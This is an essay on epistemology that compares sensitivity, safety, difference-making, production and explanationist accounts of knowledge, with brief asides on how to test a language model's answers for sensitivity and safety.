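The grandmother case no longer needs a clause about methods. Her reason is that her grandson looks healthy, and he would not look healthy if he were ill. It doesn't matter what she would then believe or who would have told her.

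Becker developed this version to solve a problem about knowing that one is not mistaken. Omar, an honest man, tells a friend that his shiny shoes are new, and she believes him. If her belief were false, she would still hold it and still think that it wasn't false. So if sensitivity applies to beliefs without a clause about methods, nobody can ever know that one of their own beliefs is not false.

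Becker instead sets out a chain of reasons. The believer thinks that her belief about the shoes isn't false because Omar is not lying or mistaken. She thinks he is not lying or mistaken because he is trustworthy, and that he is trustworthy because he has often told her the truth. Each reason has to be sensitive only to the claim it directly supports. Her past experience of Omar does not have to be sensitive to whether her belief about the shoes is false, and it isn't, since she would have had the same experience either way. Such a chain is possible because conditionals of this kind, like dependence, are not always transitive.

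The doubtful link is from Omar's honesty on this occasion to his general trustworthiness. Becker needs it to be true that if Omar were lying or mistaken about his shoes, he would not be trustworthy, and also that if the friend's belief were false, Omar would be lying or mistaken but still trustworthy. Becker calls this reading defensible but not beyond question. It is hard to see why being wrong about his shoes should make Omar untrustworthy in the first case but not in the second.

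The new version handles the implant case, provided the device would have inserted the belief without the memory of putting the glass outside. It doesn't help with Smith's case, because her reason is that the clock reads "8:22", and the clock might well have read "8:22" at another time. Becker treats sensitivity as necessary for knowledge, and so would apparently have to deny that Smith knows the time. On the ice case, Becker says only that sensitive reasons may help with inductive knowledge, and leaves the argument for elsewhere.

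### A cause's absence would not have done the same

Comesaña and Sartorio draw a different lesson from the ice and the implant. They think that causes and evidence both make a difference, but not in the sense of dependence. They begin with a principle about causes that Sartorio had defended earlier:

*c causes e only if, had c not occurred, the absence of c would not have caused e.*

This principle is weaker than requiring dependence. If e depends on c, then e would not have happened without c, so c's absence could not have caused it. The principle also allows e to happen without c, as long as c's absence doesn't cause it.

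Suppose that two assassins, Jack and Jill, want the same man dead. They agree that Jack will shoot him if a friend of theirs wears a hat that morning, and that Jill will if the friend doesn't. The friend wears a hat, and Jack shoots the man. Most people would say that wearing the hat didn't cause the death. If it did, because it caused Jack to shoot, then going bareheaded would also have caused the death, by causing Jill to shoot. Since wearing the hat and not wearing it are alike in this respect, the principle rules out the hat as a cause. But wearing the hat caused the shooting, and the shooting caused the death, so causation is not transitive.

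Suppose instead that Jack shoots while Jill stands by in case he doesn't. The death does not depend on his shot, but the shot is clearly a cause. Comesaña and Sartorio hold that it passes their test because it contributes something that its absence would not have contributed. This is open to challenge, because Jack's holding his fire would have prompted Jill to shoot, and someone who believes in causation by absences could say that his not shooting would then have caused the death. The case of the two rocks is clearer, because Billy's rock is already in the air and the absence of Suzy's throw would not have prompted anything. For philosophers such as Dowe and Beebee, who deny that absences cause anything, every event meets the condition automatically, so the principle excludes nothing.

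The matching principle for evidence is:

*E supports P, given certain background evidence, only if the absence of E does not support P, given the same background.*

The man with the implant passes because leaving the ice outside in the heat supports the claim that it melted, whereas not leaving it there would not have supported that claim, even though the device would still have made him believe it. This support also depends on his background information. If he had learned that this ice melts only at moderate temperatures, leaving it in the heat would no longer have been evidence that it had melted.

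A person may also have different evidence for the same conclusion in different situations. Comesaña and Sartorio imagine bells so loud that they temporarily blind anyone standing in front of them. Someone can know the bells are there by seeing them when they are silent or by hearing them when they ring. Hearing the bells guarantees not seeing them, but the hearing supports the conclusion, not the absence of sight.

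Comesaña and Sartorio use the principle to explain what is wrong with checking a source of information against itself. Roxanne looks at something and reasons, "It looks red, so it is red, so my colour vision didn't deceive me this time." If she did this often enough, she could apparently establish that her colour vision is reliable without ever testing it. They point out that she could equally well have reasoned, "It doesn't look red, so it isn't red, so my colour vision didn't deceive me." If looking red supported the conclusion that her vision didn't deceive her, not looking red would support it as well. The principle rules this out, so neither supports it.

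Wielenberg (2015), in *Difference-Making and Easy Knowledge*, objects that this depends on the example. Suppose Roxanne reads her car's fuel gauge and reasons, "It reads half full, so the tank is half full, so the reading was exactly right." After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is very accurate. The opposite premise doesn't lead to the same conclusion, because if the gauge doesn't read half full and the tank isn't half full, the gauge might still be badly wrong, for instance by reading full when the tank is nearly empty. The reasoning is as bad as in the colour example, but the principle no longer seems to explain why.

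In *Easy Knowledge Makes No Difference* (2015), Comesaña and Sartorio reply that the objectionable conclusion is the general claim that whenever the gauge gives a reading, the tank matches it. If the gauge does not read half full, then it is not reading half full while the tank holds some other amount. That rules out one way the general claim could be false, so it gives the claim some support. The reply keeps the principle consistent with the example, but the support is tiny. A white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black in much the same way, by not being a raven of another colour. It seems unlikely that such weak support explains why Roxanne's reasoning is bad.

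Even if the principle is true, it cannot replace sensitivity or safety as an anti-luck condition. A clock reading of "8:22" is evidence that it is 8:22, and the absence of that reading is not, so the man with the stopped clock meets the requirement just as Smith does. Comesaña and Sartorio offer the principle only as a necessary condition on evidence. It describes one way evidence can make a difference even when the person would have held the same belief without it.

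### What a tester would have to check

Someone testing for sensitivity would have to find out whether the same method would still have led to the belief that p if p were false. She has to change the fact, let the consequences follow, and see whether the method still produces the belief. If a model learned the fact in training, patching can't do this, and she would have to retrain the model on the texts people would have written if p were false.

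To test for safety, the tester instead checks whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief in slightly different circumstances. She can leave the fact as it is while she varies the circumstances and compares each answer with the truth. If the model copies its answer from the sentence about the conference, moving the conference to Sydney in the prompt is enough to make it answer "Sydney", which is false.

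She must count that answer, although it isn't the belief that Canberra is the capital. If she looked only at cases where the model said "Canberra", she would never find an error, because Canberra is the capital in all of them, and the copied answer would pass as safe. She must also consider how easily the training text could have been different, since a model that learned "Canberra" from a compiler's lucky guess could pass every test that uses a new prompt.

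## Whether ruling out luck requires production or explanation

A grandmother sees her grandson and so knows that he is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was well, and she would still have believed it. Cases like this suggest that knowledge depends on what actually happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. This makes production the obvious candidate for an anti-luck condition. Perhaps a belief is not true by luck if the fact it is about helped to produce it.

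Production can't be enough to rule out luck. When a man hits his head and the brain damage makes him believe that he has hit his head, the fact produced his belief, but he is right by luck. Requiring the fact to produce the belief is also too strict, because it would exclude Goldman's knowledge of last night's smoke, which shares only a common cause with his belief. Even if we allow common causes, it isn't clear that knowledge always needs production.

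### Knowing that an alarm has not rung

A woman is reading in her kitchen, a few feet from a working smoke alarm. She knows that it hasn't rung in the last hour, because she has heard nothing. On Hall's account an absence produces nothing, so the alarm's silence didn't produce her belief. But her belief depends on that silence, since she would have heard the alarm if it had rung.

A defender of production can reply that "the alarm has not rung" only redescribes a positive event, the horn being at rest, which Hall's broad use of "event" covers. The woman's experience of quiet is a real state of her brain, and she learned how loud the alarm is from occasions when it did ring, so real processes produced everything she relies on.

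The reply explains where her belief came from, but not why it isn't lucky. Suppose that, without her noticing, an illness has left her deaf only to the alarm's pitch. She sits in the same quiet kitchen, remembers the same earlier alarms and forms the same true belief. The same processes produce it, because no sound from the alarm reaches her in either case. But she would now have believed it whether or not the alarm rang, so she is right by luck. She differs from the woman with good hearing in what she would have believed if the alarm had rung.

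Production can account for some negative facts. If she looked at a green standby light on the alarm, light would travel from the device to her eye, but no such process connects the alarm to her when she relies on its silence.

The problem also arises for ordinary events. Suppose that Billy and Suzy's commander, in Hall's story of the bombing, knows that Enemy was in the air and would have stopped Suzy unless Billy shot him down first. The commander sees the target burning on a satellite picture and concludes that Billy shot Enemy down. This looks like knowledge, but on Hall's account the shot did not produce the bombing, so it did not produce the commander's belief either. The order that sent both pilots up did help to produce both the shot and the belief, but it would connect them equally if the commander had simply guessed without seeing the picture.

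One could require production for some facts and dependence for others, but one would then have to explain what makes both requirements ways of ruling out luck. Faraci (2019), in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, raises a similar objection to using sensitivity or safety for truths that could have been otherwise and something else for the rest. "Coincidence" isn't ambiguous in the way "bank" is, so anyone who gives two accounts of it has to explain what makes them accounts of the same thing.

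### Believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin propose explanationism, the view that to know something is to believe it because it is true. Russell's man with the stopped clock does not meet this condition. He believes that it is 8:22 because the clock reads "8:22", but the clock reads "8:22" because it *was* 8:22 when it stopped.

They point out that people already criticise beliefs in this way. Someone who wants to undermine a belief will often say, "You only believe that because ...", and name a cause that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. The condition also guarantees truth, since nobody can believe a falsehood because it is true. This matters because Linda Zagzebski had argued that any condition compatible with false belief leaves room for Gettier cases, because one can start with a false belief that meets the condition and change the story so that the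 belief is true by chance.

Everything now depends on "because". Alan Goldman (not Alvin, the author of the causal theory) had required in 1984 that the truth of the belief enter prominently into the best explanation of it. To make this more exact, Bogardus and Perrin borrow the kairetic test, which Michael Strevens devised for scientific explanations:

1. Write an argument whose premises state what influenced an outcome and whose conclusion states the outcome.
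2. Make the premises less specific, or drop them, as long as the conclusion still follows.
3. Stop when any further cut would break the inference. Whatever the remaining premises mention made a difference.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. An argument that the bottle broke might start from the premises that Suzy, in a red coat, threw a 200-gram rock straight at the bottle, that nothing got in its way, and that such a rock breaks glass. We can drop the coat and replace "200-gram" with "heavy enough", but we have to keep the throw, because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The premises leave out Billy's throw because an argument that used it would need the false premise that his rock reached the bottle while it was whole.

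To apply the test to knowledge, we start with an explanation of why a person holds a belief and remove parts until removing any more would leave the belief unexplained. The person knows if the truth of the belief is among the parts that remain.

This test checks for difference-making by removing things from the argument rather than from the world. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, but removing her throw from the argument makes the explanation fail, because the argument contains only what actually happened. The test therefore gives the same result as production in cases of preemption. Bogardus and Perrin likewise cite preemption as their reason for denying that explanation implies dependence.

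The explanation requirement agrees with dependence rather than production about absences, because an explanation's premises can state that something did not happen and needn't describe a connected process. The belief of the woman with good hearing passes, since she believes the alarm hasn't rung, and she believes this because it hasn't. The commander's belief also passes, since it is natural to say that the bombing succeeded partly because Billy shot Enemy down. Smith's belief about the time passes too, because the isotope that might have frozen her clock played no part in what she came to believe.

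Because the test lies between the two notions, it requires a list of what actually influenced the outcome but can't supply one. Someone who doesn't know whose rock hit the bottle won't find out by editing an argument. A researcher applying the test to a model's answer would likewise have to trace the original run first.

### Coincidence in mathematics

Truths that couldn't have been otherwise seem to favour explanation over dependence. Faraci borrows an example from Marc Lange. On a calculator's number pad, run along a row, column or diagonal and back again, as in 789987 or 159951. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides every one of them. This is no coincidence. If the first digit is *a* and the digits rise by *d* (which may be negative), then

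*number = 1221 × (91a + 10d)*

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37, so one proof covers all sixteen. By contrast, mathematicians know of two quite different equations with the same five positive whole-number solutions (1, 2, 3, 6 and 91), and they regard the match as a coincidence, because there seems to be no common explanation. Asking what would have happened otherwise doesn't separate the two examples, since none of these facts could have been different.

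Faraci applies this to belief. A true belief is a coincidence if the truth doesn't explain the belief, the belief doesn't explain the truth, and no single explanation covers both. Leo believes that 89 is prime because he saw it in a textbook under the heading "Some Prime Numbers", but the printer had put that heading over a list of Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He is right by coincidence. Lisa's belief that 89 is prime is not a coincidence, because she holds it after trying the possible factors.

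A defender of safety could answer that Leo might easily have picked a different number from the list, such as 55. Faraci therefore constructs a case that rules out this reply. Eula gets her beliefs about primes from a source that outputs numbers at random. The numbers all happen to be prime, and Faraci stipulates that the source would have given the same ones in every possible situation. Her beliefs therefore could not have been false, but they still seem to be true by coincidence.

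The generator example is an objection to sensitivity and safety, not to explanationism, but Bogardus and Perrin still think it fails. They agree with the philosophers Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras that a generator which *must* output primes isn't random. If it reliably outputs primes for some other reason, they see nothing wrong with trusting it.

That does not follow, because a source can be stable for an irrelevant reason. Suppose a factory has always stamped its machines with the numbers 89, 97 and 101, which come from its three founders' street addresses. A visitor takes them for a list of primes. The visitor is right by coincidence, even though nothing here is random and the numbers could not easily have been different. So Faraci's conclusion does not depend on the random generator.

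### A damaged brain, a clock and a vase

Deviant chains are as much a problem for explanationism as for production. The man who hit his head believes that he did, apparently because he did. Bogardus and Perrin discuss a similar case from Alvin Plantinga, in which a brain lesion gives a man many wildly false beliefs and one true one, that he has a brain lesion. They reply that if the lesion works at random, it explains why he believes something or other, but not why he believes this. They accept that if the lesion produced only the true belief, and did so because it was there, he would know that he had a lesion, as if an odd but reliable witness had told him. They compare the version with many false beliefs to the fake barns, where they think the truth may not be part of what explains the belief.

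In *The Explanationist and the Modalist*, Mortini describes a clock with a manufacturing defect that makes it stop at exactly 8:22, just as Russell happens to look at it. The clock reads "8:22" because it is 8:22, so Russell's belief meets the condition. But Mortini holds that nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock.

Bogardus and Perrin (2023), in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, answer that this clock is stopping but has not yet stopped. At that instant it still reads "8:22" because it is 8:22, while a moment later it will read "8:22" only because it *was* 8:22. Davies (2025) criticises most of their other replies in *Consequences of Explanationism* but finds this one adequate. The reply implies that someone who looks ten seconds later, when it is still 8:22, doesn't know the time. That seems tolerable, since the later observer is reading a stopped clock.

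Mortini prefers a version of safety that considers only situations where both the method and the environment are the same. The decay of the isotope would change Smith's environment, so her belief counts as safe. Bogardus and Perrin point out that replacing a real barn with a fake one seems to change the environment just as much. Henry's belief would then also be safe, although Mortini wants to deny that he knows.

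Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon describe a case in which Micha sees what looks like a vase on a pedestal. He is seeing a hologram, but the pedestal is hollow and contains a real vase, and a device projects an image of whatever is inside. Micha correctly believes that there is a vase in front of him, but he doesn't seem to know it.

Bogardus and Perrin reply that the vase's *location* makes no difference to Micha's belief. He would have believed the same thing if the compartment had been in another room, so the vase's being in front of him doesn't explain his belief. They accept that he knows a vase exists, much as someone who mistakes a television for a window can still learn that there is a man somewhere.

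Davies then changes the case so that the vase's location matters. In a dark gallery, a track carries a vase between three hollow pedestals. A camera follows the visitor, and the hologram appears only when the vase is inside the pedestal that the visitor is facing. Now Micha sees the hologram because the vase is in front of him. An explanationist could treat the installation as an unusual instrument and say that he knows the vase is there. But Micha doesn't know he is using an instrument, and most people who denied that he had knowledge in the first version will probably deny it here too.

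### A message garbled twice

Gualtiero Piccinini objects with a case that resembles a children's whispering game. One person knows that the rat is on the vat and says so. A second mishears this as "the cat is on the mat" and passes it on, and a third mishears that as "the rat is on the vat". The third person's belief seems to trace back to the fact, but it is true by luck.

Bogardus and Perrin distinguish two versions of the case. If the second and third people always reverse each other's mistakes, the message passes through them as a picture passes through a photographic negative, and the third person knows. If they mishear at random, the original message doesn't explain what the third person ends up believing. Other versions fall on a scale between these two.

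Davies denies that there is one scale. The two people might be bound to mishear this particular message in this particular way and still have no general tendency to correct each other. In that case the fact explains the belief, but the belief matches the fact only by luck.

He also doubts that a reliable reversal is enough for knowledge. A mother sees that her son has yellow eyes, which in the story are a symptom of his scurvy. She infers that he is a demon, and then that he has scurvy, because she thinks all demons have it. She would reason the same way about anyone with yellow eyes. She believes that he has scurvy because he does have it, but hardly anyone would say that she knows. This seems the most damaging of the cases against explanationism, since it needs neither strange machinery nor an accident in how she hears or sees.

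### What the stripping procedure leaves out

Suppose you believe there is a computer in front of you because it looks that way. "It looks that way, and you trust your eyes" is enough to derive your belief. Davies points out that the procedure would therefore remove the computer, and you would not know it was there. Bogardus and Perrin avoid this by saying that such an explanation would be incomplete, because we would still want to know *why* it looks that way. But the procedure they describe does not require a complete explanation.

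Davies suggests returning to Strevens's account. On that account, one outcome can have several stripped-down arguments, and something makes a difference to the outcome if it appears in at least one of them. This makes difference-making transitive. The computer makes a difference to how things look, and how things look makes a difference to the belief, so the computer makes a difference to the belief.

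Bogardus and Perrin had wanted to claim only that explanatory chains sometimes collapse in this way. If explanation is fully transitive, their account also covers the mother's belief about scurvy and Micha's belief in the gallery. It may also cover the copied "Canberra", because the decision that made Canberra the capital also explains why there was a hall there to hire. A model that copies the name would then come close to answering "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital.

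Overdetermination is also a problem. The partly deaf woman hears nothing both because the alarm is silent and because she can't hear its pitch, and either would be enough. If we remove her deafness from the argument first, we have to keep the alarm's silence, and she counts as knowing, but if we remove the silence first, we have to keep her deafness, and she doesn't. Counting whatever appears in at least one stripped-down argument removes the dependence on order, but then she counts as knowing, which is wrong.

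Davies also notes that the procedure requires premises that guarantee the conclusion, and no premises guarantee the outcome of a chance event. One could require only premises that make the outcome probable, or explain its probability instead of the outcome itself. Anyone who applied the test to language models would face the same choice when a program picks the next word by chance.

### Whether the fakes spoil the explanation

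Bogardus and Perrin think explanationism can account for people's divided reactions to the fake barns. They suggest that as the fakes multiply, it becomes more plausible that Henry has the impression of a barn because he is in a district full of things that look like barns. They compare this to a car that drives through a mess of nails and screws. One particular nail punctured the tyre, but we can explain the puncture by citing the mess, without mentioning that nail. If this rival explanation of Henry's impression is right, he doesn't know that he is seeing a barn. They leave open whether it is right, and consider it a virtue that the theory gives no clear verdict on an unclear case.

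Mortini objects that an ordinary farming district is also full of things that look like barns, since it has many real barns. If the rival explanation were good enough in the district with fake barns, it should also be good enough in the ordinary one, and then nobody would know a barn by sight.

Davies argues that explanationists have to say that Henry knows. The reason for denying that the barn explains his belief is that he could easily have had the belief without a barn. That assumes a safety condition on explanation, on which one thing explains another only if the second could not easily have happened without the first. Bogardus and Perrin can't use this condition, because combined with explanationism it implies that knowledge requires safety, which they reject because of the Atomic Clock. The real barn caused Henry's impression, just as the nail punctured the tyre, however many other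 nails lay around it.

Davies seems right about this. The result isn't a disaster for explanationism, since many people say that such a driver knows, but explanationists can no longer claim to explain why others disagree.

### Conclusions that the facts do not explain

Smith knows that Jones bought something for $7, sold it for $8, bought it back for $9 and sold it again for $10. He does the sum and concludes that Jones made $2. Davies holds that Smith knows this even though the $2 profit does not explain his belief. Smith believes it because he knows about the four trades and can add.

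Bogardus and Perrin had already answered that deduction lets a person "see" the conclusion in the premises, as one sees the picture in a finished jigsaw. Davies asks what this seeing is. If it is knowing, it can't explain the belief, because Smith doesn't know the answer before he believes it. If it is the act of concluding that Jones made $2, the profit doesn't explain that act any better than it explains the belief. If it is something else, the only reason to believe it exists is that explanationism requires it.

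Davies finds the same gap in everyday knowledge of things out of sight. Someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes a minute later that it is in the basement. The bag's being there doesn't explain the belief. In another of his examples, adapted from experiments by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, Smith puts a 1936 coin into a piggy bank and still believes the next morning that there is one inside. Consider three versions:

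- The coin is still there.
- A thief has taken it, but the bank happens to contain another coin from 1936.
- Smith misread a coin from 1938, but the bank happens to contain one from 1936.

Most people would presumably say that he knows in the first version but not in the third. According to explanationism, he doesn't know in any of them, because in each version the coin's presence this morning doesn't explain his belief.

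A looser condition, one that allows cases where whatever explains the belief also explains the fact, does better. Alan Goldman came to accept such cases, and Faraci's account of coincidence leaves room for them too. Jones's four trades explain both the profit and Smith's belief in it. Putting the coin in the bank explains both its presence and the belief in the first version, but not in the other two. This condition is close to Alvin Goldman's Pattern 2, with explanation in place of causation, and it has the same problem, since the Big Bang helps to explain nearly everything. Faraci answers that coincidence comes in degrees and that context determines which connections matter. That is plausible, but it leaves the condition much vaguer than "believing something because it is true".

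### Six cases compared

The table applies dependence, production and explanation to the same six beliefs. "Explains" has Bogardus and Perrin's strict sense, in which the fact itself must explain the belief. An asterisk marks an entry that is contested or uncertain. The commander's case is invented, so the verdict on it is a guess. Whether Henry's belief depends on the fact is determined by what would have stood in the field instead of the barn. In the Atomic Clock case, one can doubt that a time of day produces anything, though it is natural to say that a working clock reads "8:22" because it is 8:22.

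| Case | Does the belief depend on the fact? | Does the fact produce the belief? | Does the fact explain the belief? | Do most writers grant knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: the grandmother sees that her grandson is well | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Double prevention: the commander infers that Billy shot Enemy down | Yes | No | Yes | Probably* |
| Deviant chain: a blow to the head makes a man believe that he hit his head | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No |
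| Common cause: Goldman infers last night's smoke from the fire | No | No | No* | Yes |
| Fake barns: Henry sees the one real barn | Unclear* | Yes | Yes* | Divided* |
| Atomic Clock: Smith reads a working clock that could easily have frozen | No | Yes* | Yes | Yes* |
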